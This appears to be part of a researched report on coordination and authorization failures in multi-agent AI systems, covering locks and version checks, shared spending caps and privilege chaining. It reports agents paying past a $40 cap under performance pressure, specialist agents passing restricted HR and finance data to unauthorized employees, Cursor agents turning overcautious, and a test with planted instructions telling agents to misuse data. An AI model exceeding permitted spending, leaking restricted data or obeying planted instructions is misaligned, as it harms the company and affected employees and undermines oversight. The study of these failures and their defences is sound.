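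Agents are also bad at managing locks themselves. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an experiment at Cursor, an AI coding software company, in which agents used a shared file to claim tasks. They forgot to release locks, tried to take locks they already held, and sometimes changed the file without a lock. Even when locking worked, twenty agents completed only as much work as two or three.

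### Version checks and restarts

Version checks let agents work without waiting. Each record has a version number that goes up with every change. An agent sends the number it last read with each write, and the database refuses the write if that number is out of date. Salesforce's *OCAPI Optimistic Locking* describes such a check in an ordinary online-shop platform, which returns error 409 when two programs change the same object at once.

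In the store-credit example, the database would reject the support agent's write of $125 because the billing agent had already changed the balance. The support agent must then read the new balance and recalculate. If it just resends $125 with the new version number, it erases the billing agent's deduction. The check must also be part of the write itself, because an earlier check can be out of date by the time the write happens, as it was in the program that started the DynamoDB outage.

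The software has to check everything an agent has read. Checking only the record the agent changes would have missed the canary, because the release agent created a new service and read geo's image without changing it. STORM, which Liu and colleagues built, does this broader check for code. If any file an agent has read has since changed, STORM rejects the agent's write, sends the agent the current text and lists what changed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, projects built this way passed 82.5% of their tests on average, compared with 63.8% when agents worked on separate copies that were merged later and 66.4% for a single agent. With two other models, though, the single agent did slightly better than STORM on this measure.

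Agents read broadly, so a check on everything they have read will reject many harmless writes. In the canary case, the release agent had listed every service at the start, so each of the three repairs counted as a conflict. The release agent had to discard about 32 seconds of work and start again, and the pair took 63.7 seconds.

The number of restarts grows quickly with the length of the task. Suppose the records an agent has read change at random, r times an hour on average. The chance of no change during a task of T hours is e^(−rT), so the agent needs e^(rT) attempts on average. If a change occurs every half hour on average, a five-minute task takes about 1.2 attempts, but a two-hour task takes about 55. Engineers can split a long task into short steps and check each one separately, but then other agents can see and use half-finished work.

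Version checking may add only modest overhead to short tasks. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found that one form of it increased token use by about 8% on one workload and by no detectable amount on others. Locks multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan also reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

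Another option is to tolerate conflicts and clean up later. Cursor's agents became overcautious even after the company replaced locks with version checks, so it had some agents plan and others carry out tasks. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that the final system made up to about 1,000 code changes an hour. Agents sometimes edited the same code, and others soon fixed the resulting errors. Fixing errors later is reasonable for software that nobody uses until it passes its tests, but customers may act on a wrong payment or message before anyone corrects it.

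### Notices and selective repair

*CoAgent* takes advantage of something that ordinary database programs can't do. A language model can read a notice that a record has changed, work out whether the change matters and correct only the affected part of its work. All the agents' tool calls pass through CoAgent's middleware, a layer of software between them and the shared systems. It works as follows:

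1. The middleware puts the agents in a fixed order when they start. The final result should be what they would have produced by working one after another in that order.
2. An agent that reads a record gets the value left by the agents before it in the order, without any changes by later agents.
3. Writes take effect immediately. If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the middleware adds a notice to the later agent's next input. The model then decides whether to revise its work.
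4. If two writes arrive in the wrong order, the middleware undoes the later agent's write, applies the earlier agent's and then puts the later one back. For this purpose, every tool must come with a way to undo its writes.
5. An action with no undo, such as a payment, waits until every earlier agent has finished.

The fixed order keeps agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose one agent must set price x to half of price y, another must set y to half of x, and both prices start at $8. Without an order, both agents write $4, are notified of each other's change, write $2, and keep halving the prices. With an order, the first agent sets x to $4 and receives no notices about y. The second is notified of the change to x and sets y to $2, just as it would have if it had started after the first finished.

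In the canary case, the repair agent was first in the order. When it changed geo's image, the release agent received a notice, looked up the image again and corrected the canary with one command. This took 6.4 seconds, and the release agent kept the rest of its work.

The researchers compared the methods on ten workloads, five in a simulated office and five on a live cluster. Each workload paired an existing test task with one they wrote to conflict with it. Two agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash did each pair ten times with each method.

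| Method | Canary case | Average speed, ten workloads | Average token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 50.2 s | 1× | 1× |
| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong result | about 1.5× | about 1× |
| Locks | 53.1 s | 1.04× | above 1× |
| Version checks with restart | 63.7 s | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | 1.4× | 1.15× |

Only 13% of the uncoordinated trials gave a result that matched what the agents would have produced working one after another, in either order. Locks and version checks were far more accurate, but locks caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial and version checks caused 0.95 restarts. CoAgent was about 5 percentage points less accurate than agents working one after another, but it kept most of the speed of uncoordinated work.

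Because the researchers chose tasks that would collide, the 13% doesn't measure how often uncoordinated agents fail in practice. The design also favors CoAgent over restarts, which waste little work when conflicts are rare. For short tasks that seldom overlap, ordinary version checks are probably better, since they don't depend on a model's judgment. CoAgent's advantage should be greatest for long tasks on heavily used records, but the researchers never tested more than two agents at once on these workloads.

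### Using CoAgent across an organization

CoAgent's guarantee requires every change to pass through its middleware, which is hard to achieve in an organization where many agents come inside purchased software and employees also edit records by hand. Each tool must also correctly declare what it reads and writes. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made such declarations too narrow in their own system, 66 of 200 violations got through.

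Another gap is in tracking information that an agent remembers. Khan's S-Bus middleware uses an agent's look-ups over a whole session to reconstruct what the agent relied on, but Khan estimates that this covers less than 70% of the reads that influenced the agent's work.

Agents that work through a general command line are hard to track, because one command can change almost anything. CoAgent therefore has a separate agent build specific tools on request. Over 71 cluster-repair tasks, this agent built 25 tools, and the agent using them completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary command line. The result suggests that restricting agents to registered tools need not make them less capable. It is not evidence about collisions, because the improvement came mostly from the tools directing the agent toward likely faults.

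The guarantee also applies only once all the agents have finished and no notices are waiting. Until then, people and other software can see wrong values, such as the bad image in the canary before its repair. In a company where new agents start every few minutes, that may never happen. A payment could also wait hours for one slow agent earlier in the order.

Models seem fairly good at judging whether a notice matters. In 5 of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent wrongly decided that a notice didn't matter. In an experiment in *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a telephone company's support agent made a change that was then silently undone. In all 15 episodes, the agent redid the change after a single notice. But every notice was relevant, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would ignore an irrelevant one.

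If an agent has a 5% chance of misjudging each notice, independent of the others, it has about a 40% chance of misjudging at least one of ten notices. Information about another agent's work can also do harm if the agents' owners want different things, as it did when Mediratta and colleagues showed agents the edit history. A notice can't determine which of two conflicting instructions should take priority, as when Anthropic told agents to rewrite the same program in different languages.

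### Undoing what an agent has done

Compensation means undoing a completed step with a second action, such as canceling a booking. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that compensation is a separate operation that can itself fail, may need its own permissions, and may not reverse every consequence. For example, a customer may already have spent a credit issued by mistake.

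Undoing a change is harder still when other agents have since edited the same record. Suppose an agent changes a customer's address, a second agent corrects the phone number, and the software then undoes the first change by restoring the whole old record. This erases the phone correction, so the undo has caused a lost update. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with others running at the same time. CoAgent handles this by undoing later writes first, but only if it has a record of all of them. Few systems have any undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory over long periods, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works.

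Some actions are better held back until the rest of a task is final. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that agents tried to send during tasks that later failed or became invalid. A system that relied on compensation let 400 through, while one that held emails until the end let none through. But holding actions back doesn't help if a task ends with two that can't be undone, such as a bank transfer and an email. If the transfer goes through and the email keeps failing, the task remains half done, because the middleware can't make two outside services act together.

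## Shared limits exceeded by individually permitted actions

Companies often cap a total, such as the compensation one customer can receive in a quarter, but an agent's permissions usually limit only its own actions. If n agents can each spend up to L, together they can spend up to nL, so the individual limits guarantee that spending stays within a total cap C only when nL ≤ C. In the compensation workflow that Ma and colleagues simulated, five agents could each pay a customer $20 without approval, for a total of $100, although the cap was $40.

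Agents can exceed a cap like this because nobody adds up their payments. The support and retention agents, which each paid $25, would have exceeded it even if they had taken turns.

Agents that check the total can still break the cap if one checks before another has paid. Suppose the customer has already received $20, so $20 remains. The support agent looks up the balance, and the retention agent does the same a minute later. Both find $20 available and pay it, which brings the total to $60. Taking turns would have helped here, because the later agent would have found nothing left. A version check on each payment record would not catch the problem, because both agents add a new payment instead of changing an existing one. If all five agents check before anyone has paid, each finds $40 available, and together they can pay out $100.

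### How five service agents broke a $40 cap

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a simulated customer's requests arrived one after another, so this timing problem did not arise. The customer, played by GPT-5.6 Sol, opened five tickets over twelve days in a single quarter and asked for compensation without mentioning earlier payouts. A fixed plan sent each ticket to a different agent: support, retention, billing, service recovery or escalation. Each agent could pay the customer only once. A sixth agent, in finance, reviewed any payment above $20 and had instructions to reject by default. All six agents ran on the same model.

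Nothing enforced the $40 cap, which was in an employee handbook that the agents could find only by searching the company's documents. Every agent could look up the payment history, but it listed separate payments with no total. The software also blocked handoff messages that mentioned past compensation.

The agents had reasons not to check the history. Doing so took six simulated minutes, and the target time for closing a ticket was between six and ten minutes. Paying the customer at least $10 to $15, depending on the issue, raised the satisfaction score by two points, while paying nothing lowered it by one. Half the runs added strong performance pressure through tougher wording in the instructions, a warning flag on the agents' dashboard and messages from a manager.

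| | Mild pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the cap through permitted payments | 21 of 30 (70.0%) | 26 of 30 (86.7%) |
| Average total paid to the customer | $62.83 | $71.96 |
| Average number of agents that paid | 3.70 | 3.93 |
| Time targets met | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Overall, the agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs (78.3%) with payments that were each within the $20 limit. One more run exceeded the cap but didn't meet that definition. Strong pressure raised the failure rate by 16.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 30.0), and agents under it checked the payment history less often. But the failure was also common under mild pressure, which kept the same time costs and satisfaction scores. The experiment had no condition without those incentives.

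In 68.8% of the 48 runs that exceeded the $40 cap, the agent whose payment exceeded it could already see the earlier total. Across all 48 runs, only 12.5% of these agents had searched the policy, and only one explicitly acknowledged the cap. In one run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 had already reached the cap. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, and then the service recovery agent read the new total of $50 and paid $15, bringing it to $65.

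Showing agents the payment history is therefore not enough if they don't know the rule that applies to it. Putting the cap in every agent's instructions would probably prevent many of these failures, but Ma and colleagues varied only the pressure, so their results don't show how many. The customer in their study was also trying to collect from every agent, which most customers don't do.

GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol each broke the cap in two of six runs, while five models, including Grok 4.20 Reasoning, Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 3, broke it in all six. But two failures in six runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 10% to 70%.

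### A check at the point of payment

Ma and colleagues then had AI agents diagnose and repair the workflow. An auditing agent examined a run in which four roles had paid a total of $54.99, and traced the failure to the fact that nothing added up the credits when each was paid. A second agent changed the code, and a third approved the change after two rounds of review. In the repaired workflow, every credit goes through one shared payment function, which adds it to everything the customer has received that quarter from any role and blocks it if the total would exceed $40. The function also blocks a payment if the customer, the quarter or the payer's authority is missing.

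The repaired workflow did not exceed the cap in any of 20 new runs. All 20 used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already one of the two best models. At its earlier rate of one failure in three runs, it would have failed about seven times, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. Twenty runs without a failure are still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%. But the new check is ordinary code that adds up payments, so it should enforce the cap with weaker models too, as long as they can't pay in any other way.

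After the repair, there were several runs in which the function blocked one agent's request and finance also rejected it, but another agent then issued the payment under its own $20 authority. The total stayed within $40, but finance's decision had no effect. To prevent this, the payment function would have to check for earlier rejections as well as earlier payments.

### Quotas, approvers and reservations

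A company could also divide the $40 in advance or send every payment to one approver. The table compares these options with a ledger that reserves money before an agent spends it.

| Method | Delay per payment | Unused budget | Dependence on one service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of $8 for each role | None | $32 if the customer deals with only one role | None |
| Central approver | 8 minutes in the simulation, plus any queue | Little, unless the approver is overcautious | Payments stop if the approver is unavailable |
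| Ledger with reservations | Usually a fraction of a second | Money reserved for payments that never happen | Payments stop if the ledger is unavailable |

Quotas are the only method here that works without any communication between agents. But they can leave money unspent, and they can also make each payment too small to have any effect. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, a payment improved customer satisfaction only once it reached $10 to $15, so a company that divided $40 into five $8 quotas could spend it all without satisfying any customers. The company also has to know how many agents can make payments, and few organizations keep a complete inventory. A sixth agent with the same $8 quota would raise the possible total to $48.

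A central approver can use the full budget and decide which complaint deserves it most, but it may be slow. In the simulation, an eight-minute approval took at least as long as the target time for every role except retention. An approver that spends eight minutes on each request and handles one at a time can process 7.5 an hour. If 40 agents start 240 tasks an hour and a tenth of those involve a payment, the company needs at least four approvers. Two of them could then approve payments to the same customer at the same time without seeing each other's decisions, so the approvers also need a shared ledger.

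A ledger with reservations tracks P, the amount already paid, and R, the amount reserved for payments in progress. A payment goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks to reserve an amount x.
2. In one indivisible step, the ledger checks whether P + R + x ≤ $40 and, if so, adds x to R. No other request can come between the check and the addition.
3. The agent makes the payment, and the ledger moves x from R to P. If the agent gives up, the ledger subtracts x from R instead.

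P + R can then never exceed $40. When two agents both request the last $20, the first request to arrive gets it, and the other agent learns immediately that nothing is left. An agent should reserve the money before it promises the customer anything. If the limit is checked only at payment, the agent may have to withdraw an offer.

Reservations suit slow agents better than locks do. An agent that reserves $15 and spends ten minutes on the case leaves the other $25 available, whereas a lock on the customer's budget would make every other agent wait. But an agent that crashes leaves its money reserved, so reservations need an expiry time. If reservations expire too soon, a slow agent may try to pay after the ledger has released its money to another agent. The payment service therefore has to refuse expired reservations.

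The ledger also allocates money first-come, first-served, so two minor complaints in January can use up the money needed for a serious one in March. It protects the cap only if all compensation to the customer goes through it, including refunds, vouchers and waived fees.

A company can combine methods to reduce its dependence on the ledger. For example, each of the five roles could have $4 to spend freely, with the other $20 in a shared pool that agents must reserve from before spending. If the ledger fails, agents can still make small payments, and the total stays within $40.

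### Knight Capital's missing firm-wide limit

Trading firms have dealt with the same problem for years because each runs many programs that spend the firm's money. The best-known loss happened at Knight Capital, a US broker, on August 1, 2012. It began with a faulty software rollout rather than an interaction between separately owned programs, but it is relevant because Knight had no automatic firm-wide limit to stop the error from growing.

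The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician missed one of eight servers when Knight was installing new code. The servers sent customers' orders to the exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which was still on the missed server. That function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but Knight had accidentally disabled this stopping mechanism in 2005. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the requests were complete, but this information didn't reach the server.

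Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want, and it owed $3.15 billion of stock it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight did have limits, but none that could stop the router:

- Some trading groups had limits on their positions, but these ignored orders that were still outstanding. In the notation above, they counted P and left out R.
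- The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to any automatic control.
- The main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades had happened. It gave no alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.
- One trading group had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, but it didn't cover the router.

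Senior staff noticed the growing positions soon after the market opened. They couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from, because the account mixed positions from several sources. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began making the same error. A ledger for agents should therefore record which agent made each payment, as well as the total.

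Whether a limit applies to the net or the gross position also matters. Knight's purchases and sales nearly canceled out, so its net position was only about $350 million. Its gross position, which adds purchases and sales together, was $6.65 billion.

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, already required an automatic firm-wide limit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate". Such a limit would not have prevented Knight's faulty rollout, but it could have stopped the orders long before 45 minutes had passed. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

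A firm can have several separate controls and still lack a firm-wide one. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) told brokers that use several stand-alone control systems to coordinate them. Many evidently found this difficult, since *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, still lists overreliance on stand-alone systems among FINRA's inspection findings. A company that buys agents from several vendors is in a similar position, because each vendor's spending limit usually covers only that vendor's agents.

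### Algorithms that trade with their own firm

Programs inside one firm can also act against each other without exceeding any limit. On the morning of October 15, 2014, the yield on 10-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within twelve minutes, without a clear cause. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), written jointly by staff from five public bodies, examined the trades and found an unusual amount of self-trading, in which the same firm is both buyer and seller.

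| Self-trading as a share of 10-year trading | Bonds | Futures |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison days | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| October 15, whole day | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| While prices rose | 14.9% | 11.5% |
| While prices fell back | 1.2% | 4.8% |

Most of the self-trading came from firms that trade with their own money. The report suggests this may be because they run several separate algorithms at once. One algorithm might post standing offers to buy and sell, while another buys whenever it detects certain conditions. If the second algorithm accepts the first one's offer, both have worked as intended, but the firm has traded with itself and its holdings haven't changed.

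While prices rose, self-trades also accounted for nearly a fifth of the excess of buyer-initiated over seller-initiated trades in the 10-year bond, so they may have made demand look stronger than it was. But the report could not determine whether self-trading contributed to the price swing. The swing may instead have increased self-trading, as FIA PTG, the trading firms' industry group, argued in *What IS a Self-Trade, Anyway?* (2015). With fewer participants in the market, a firm's order was more likely to meet another order from the same firm. This explanation fits the Treasury report's finding that banks withdrew nearly all their offers to sell bonds during parts of the price rise.

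A limit on a firm's net position can't detect self-trading, because the purchase and the sale cancel exactly. A separate rule, FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, took effect seven weeks before the price swing and requires firms to have procedures to prevent a pattern of self-trades from a single algorithm or from related ones. It generally treats unintentional self-trades between unrelated algorithms as genuine.

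FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) treats algorithms in the smallest unit of a firm's internal controls as related unless the firm can show otherwise, for example by showing that different people supervise them or that barriers prevent them from sharing information. This makes sense for a rule against misleading trading volume, since two independent teams may really want to make opposite trades. It is a poor model for a company that wants to avoid wasting its own money, because agents with different supervisors and no shared information are the most likely to work against each other by accident.

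Exchanges offer a more direct remedy. A firm can mark its orders so that the exchange's matching engine, the software that pairs buyers with sellers, rejects any match between two of them. This works even if neither algorithm has information about the other's orders, because both orders pass through the same engine. Some exchanges require certain participants to use this setting, but elsewhere it is voluntary, and according to the Treasury report, not every firm uses it.

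## Privilege chaining through delegation

Companies limit what each agent can read, change and spend. But agents also delegate tasks to one another. An employee's assistant that can't open personnel files may be able to query an HR agent that can, and the answer may include something the employee has no right to see. Privilege chaining happens when the original requester gains access, through a series of agents, to data or actions it could not reach directly.

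### Permissions, credentials and delegation

A permission allows a specific operation on a specific thing, such as reading a particular payslip. A program proves it has certain permissions by presenting a credential, such as a secret key or a token that expires after an hour. In delegation, one agent asks another to act or fetch information for it. The second agent usually uses its own credential, which may grant far more permissions than the first agent's.

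*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which decides whether to allow it. A payroll system can correctly authenticate the HR agent and still have no information about which employee the agent is working for.

Common credentials don't fill this gap. A static key works for whoever holds it. An OAuth token, which an app receives when a user clicks "allow", is narrower, but a typical permission such as "send email" doesn't specify the recipient or the task. A workload identity proves which program is running, but not on whose behalf. Surapani and colleagues describe how the gap widens with each handoff. The first agent passes on a summary of the task, and the next agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies only that second agent.

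### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers using its compiler could name a file where it should write debugging information. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in a system directory, so its engineers gave the compiler permission to write to that directory.

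The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging information, and the compiler overwrote the records using a permission the user didn't have.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the user and Tymshare, with no way to specify which it was using. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until somebody gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. An agent's owner can easily repeat this mistake, since giving the HR agent access to another database might also expose that data to everyone who can question the agent.

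Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the condition formally. Let Priv(x) be the set of permissions that x has, and let (o, r) be the permission to perform operation o on resource r. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U and a deputy D such that:

1. (o, r) is not in Priv(U);
2. (o, r) is in Priv(D);
3. U sends D a request; and
4. as a consequence of that request, D performs o on r.

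None of the four parts of the condition requires intent, so the failure can happen without an attacker. The billing records would have been lost even if the user had picked the file name by accident. The condition also covers cases where an employee asks an innocent question and receives a colleague's performance rating.

Taken literally, the definition covers too much. An employee who can't write to the payroll database may still properly ask an HR agent to update their own bank details. Gallo therefore lets Priv(U) include whatever U is entitled to cause, even if another program has to carry it out. This makes the definition workable, but a company then has to decide what each person may obtain through others, which a list of direct permissions doesn't include.

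Language models are particularly prone to this failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever gives them an instruction. An HR agent also accepts any request that somebody can put into words, so there are more ways to make it misuse its authority than there were with Tymshare's compiler, which could be misled only through a file name.

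### How far a request can travel

A company can map the problem by drawing each agent as a point, with an arrow from one agent to another if the second accepts requests from the first. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar graph. An arrow in it might lead from a user to the user's own calendar but not to a colleague's. But if an agent can open both calendars, a path leads from the user through the agent to the colleague's calendar.

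Let P(a) be the permissions of agent a. If no agent checks who is behind a request, then a's effective reach is the union of the permissions of every agent it can reach by following arrows, including itself:

E(a) = ⋃ P(b), over every agent b reachable from a.

If authority must narrow at each step, a request that travels from a₀ through a₁ to aₙ can use only the permissions that all of them have:

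P(a₀) ∩ P(a₁) ∩ … ∩ P(aₙ).

Suppose an employee named Dana has an assistant that can query the HR agent, which can query the payroll agent. The payroll agent accepts requests only from the HR agent.

| Permission | Dana's assistant | HR agent | Payroll agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the staff directory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read Dana's pay | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read everyone's performance ratings | No | Yes | No |
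| Read everyone's pay | No | No | Yes |
| Change anyone's bank details | No | No | Yes |

Without checks, Dana's assistant can use all five permissions, including the power to redirect a colleague's salary. Yet each arrow looks reasonable to the people who approved it. HR wants employees to get answers, and payroll has restricted its agent to requests from HR. If 1,000 employees have such assistants, the single arrow from HR to payroll expands what all of those assistants can do.

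With narrowing, a request that passes through HR to payroll can use only the first permission, reading the directory. This is safe but too strict, because Dana is entitled to see her own pay. The HR agent lacks that permission, and under Gallo's rule a permission lost at one step can't be regained later. The company could let Dana's assistant ask the payroll agent directly, and then the intersection would include her pay. It could also give the HR agent a narrow right to request an employee's pay on that employee's behalf.

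The union is a worst case, since it assumes that every agent agrees to every request. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) simulated it with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised agent with a shared credential could take all 8,100, compared with an average of 1.5 when each delegation narrowed the credential to the task. These numbers follow almost directly from the set-up, because the shared credential permitted every action by design.

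Their review of common agent software is more informative. They found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, had no built-in limits on delegated authority. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, ties each token to one server but doesn't narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells an authorization product, so they have an interest in finding gaps. But their finding about the three frameworks is easy to believe, because none of them is presented as controlling authorization.

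### Harmless questions, restricted answers

In one of their simulated workflows, Ma and colleagues tested whether agents would notice the problem on their own. An employee asked an assistant an ordinary planning question that didn't ask for private data. The assistant could search only a public directory, so it had to ask a specialist agent in HR, finance or security, which could open the complete record. Ten models each did three runs per department, for a total of 90 runs.

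In one finance run, an employee named Alex asked about a project's third-quarter budget. Alex had permission to see six fields, such as the project's owner and its public budget status. The specialist also returned four restricted fields, including a vendor's sealed bid of $2,437,910, and the assistant passed them all to Alex.

Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs (77.8%). The specialist disclosed it in 73 runs, and the assistant held it back in only three of those. The rate for individual models ranged from one run in nine to all nine.

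| Restricted information | Runs in which it reached the employee |
|---|---|
| Pay (HR) | 0 of 30 |
| Performance rating (HR) | 21 of 30 |
| Performance-plan or watch status (HR) | 21 of 30 |
| Each restricted budget field (finance) | 18 to 20 of 30 |
| Incident status (security) | 27 of 30 |
| Containment plan (security) | 24 of 30 |

The zero for pay suggests that models treat some kinds of information, including salaries, as private by default. But company policy restricted the other fields too, and the models' defaults didn't match it.

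The specialist could have checked the employee's access by asking the assistant a question through a tool it had. The software would have replied with the employee's verified identity and permissions. Specialists used the tool in only six of the 90 runs, always after they had read the record, and they asked about business details, such as which fiscal year the employee meant. None asked who the employee was or what the employee was allowed to see.

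The tool's description may partly explain this result, because it said only that the tool sent a question to the delegating agent. Specialists might have used the tool more if it had been labeled as a permission check. But the specialists in those six runs were told the employee's permissions anyway, and none of them used the information to limit its answer.

Ma and colleagues also chose settings that made disclosure likely. The request to the specialist didn't include the employee's identity, and the specialist's tool returned every field. The specialist had instructions to trust internal colleagues and give complete answers, and the restricted fields were relevant to the question. All these settings were in place at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

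Each restricted field contained a unique marker, but searching the answers for those markers found only 32 of the 70 disclosures. In the others, the agents had paraphrased the restricted information, for example by giving a forecast as "18% unfavorable variance". A language model acting as judge found the rest, and searching for a list of telltale phrases gave the same verdict as the judge in 84 of 90 runs.

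### Sending the requester's permissions along

The repair required each request to a specialist to include the employee's identity, the subject of the record, the fields that employee was allowed to see, and the question. Trusted software checked the identity and permissions against its own records and company policy, so an assistant couldn't satisfy the check by writing "this is for Alex" in the question. The software also rejected incomplete requests before the specialist started.

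After the repair, Ma and colleagues found no unauthorized disclosure in 20 new runs, again too few to rule out occasional failures. All 20 used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the ten models in the main delegation experiment, so there is no rate for that model from before the repair to compare with. The specialist could still open the full record, and only its instructions limited it to returning the permitted fields, so a model that follows instructions less reliably might still disclose the rest.

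It is also unclear how useful the repaired agents were. Ma and colleagues counted a response as successful if it contained at least one keyword related to the task, and all 20 passed. In one of these runs, the software rejected three badly formed requests to the finance specialist. The assistant fell back on the public directory, told Alex that the allocation was "pending", and suggested confirming it with the project owner. The specialist contributed nothing to this answer, so some of the improvement may have come from delegation failing altogether.

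A stronger version puts the rule in the tool that reads the record. With field-level access rules, the tool returns only the fields that the employee may see, so the specialist never receives the restricted ones and can't disclose them. This works only if the request carries the employee's identity. In Ma and colleagues' software, the field-level control refuses the whole request if it has no verified requester, because the control would otherwise have to apply the specialist's own permissions, which cover everything.

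*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls the requester's permission necessary but not sufficient. For example, a finance director may be allowed to see every salary, but an agent booking the director's travel has no reason to fetch that data. Preventing this requires limiting access by task as well as by person.

### Credentials that shrink with each handoff

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) limits delegated tasks by issuing a separate grant for each delegation. The grant specifies the agent that holds it, the purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, the permitted destinations, and how many further times the agent may delegate. An agent can pass on a narrower grant but never a broader one. For example, an agent that summarizes a confidential contract could let a formatting agent rewrite the text and send it only to the user. Software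 outside the language model checks every action against the grant.

The researchers tested this on five office workflows containing planted instructions that told agents to misuse data. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, data leaked in 38 of 45 unprotected runs and 9 of 45 protected ones. All 45 ordinary tasks still succeeded.

All nine remaining leaks came from a code-review workflow in which the agent's legitimate job was to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no permission check can prevent such leaks if it ignores message content. Such a check must treat a harmless comment and one containing a secret the same way when they have the same sender, purpose, data label and destination. Since it has to allow the harmless comment, it also allows the one with the secret. A filter that inspected content stopped every leak in a related test with scripted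 agents, but it let only 20% of ordinary tasks finish.

In that scripted test, data leaked in 20% of runs with a plain list of permitted destinations, the same rate as with DelegateGuard. In other cases, DelegateGuard's more elaborate grants blocked all five attempts to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination and all five attempts to act after the task had been canceled, while the plain list allowed all ten.

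For Dana's HR agent, the method would work only if the performance rating had a label marking it as restricted, and that label stayed attached when the agent paraphrased the rating. The prototype relies on labels staying attached in this way, which is a demanding assumption given how often the agents in Ma and colleagues' experiment paraphrased restricted data.

### Rules against combinations

Two permissions can be harmless separately and dangerous together. An agent may need to read confidential documents for one part of its job and email people outside the company for another, but an agent that does both can send the documents out. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, therefore adds forbidden combinations to an agent's permissions. A scope has four parts: the resources R, the types of action A, the classes of data D, and the forbidden pairs of actions X. When one agent delegates to another,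 their scopes combine as

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

An agent that delegates a task passes on all of its prohibitions and may add more, but it can't pass on permissions it doesn't have. The software records the agents' actions during a session and refuses any that would complete a forbidden pair.

Muruaga proves that this prevents every prohibited outcome if each one requires at least one of the listed pairs. The guarantee therefore depends on the list being complete. In a public set of 544 simulated data thefts, the full list blocked every case, but removing a single pair let 39.9% through. Pairs also don't cover some longer routes, such as copying data to another place before sending it, so the system also needs rules for sequences of three or more actions.

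The guarantee also requires the software to check actions one at a time. If one agent reads a confidential file while another sends an email, both may pass the check before either action appears in the history. The same timing problem lets two agents both spend the same last $20 of a budget.

The history covers only one session, which is a larger gap for separately owned agents. Muruaga found that splitting a forbidden pair across two sessions gets past the check. An HR agent and a marketing agent with different owners will normally run in different sessions, so they could complete a forbidden pair without anyone trying to evade the rule. Closing this gap would require a history that tracks the data from one owner's agent to the next.

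### Withdrawing permission during a task

An agent may lose its right to act while it is still working, for example because the user cancels the task, an employee changes jobs, or a credential leaks. Delegation makes permissions harder to revoke because other agents may already be acting on the original request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after the agent that started them is shut down. It argues that a change in permissions must interrupt running agents, since a check at the start of a long task soon goes out of date.

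DelegateGuard records which grant came from which. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant that descends from it, and the software checks the whole chain of grants before each action. A formatting agent that resumes after the user has canceled the task therefore can't send anything.

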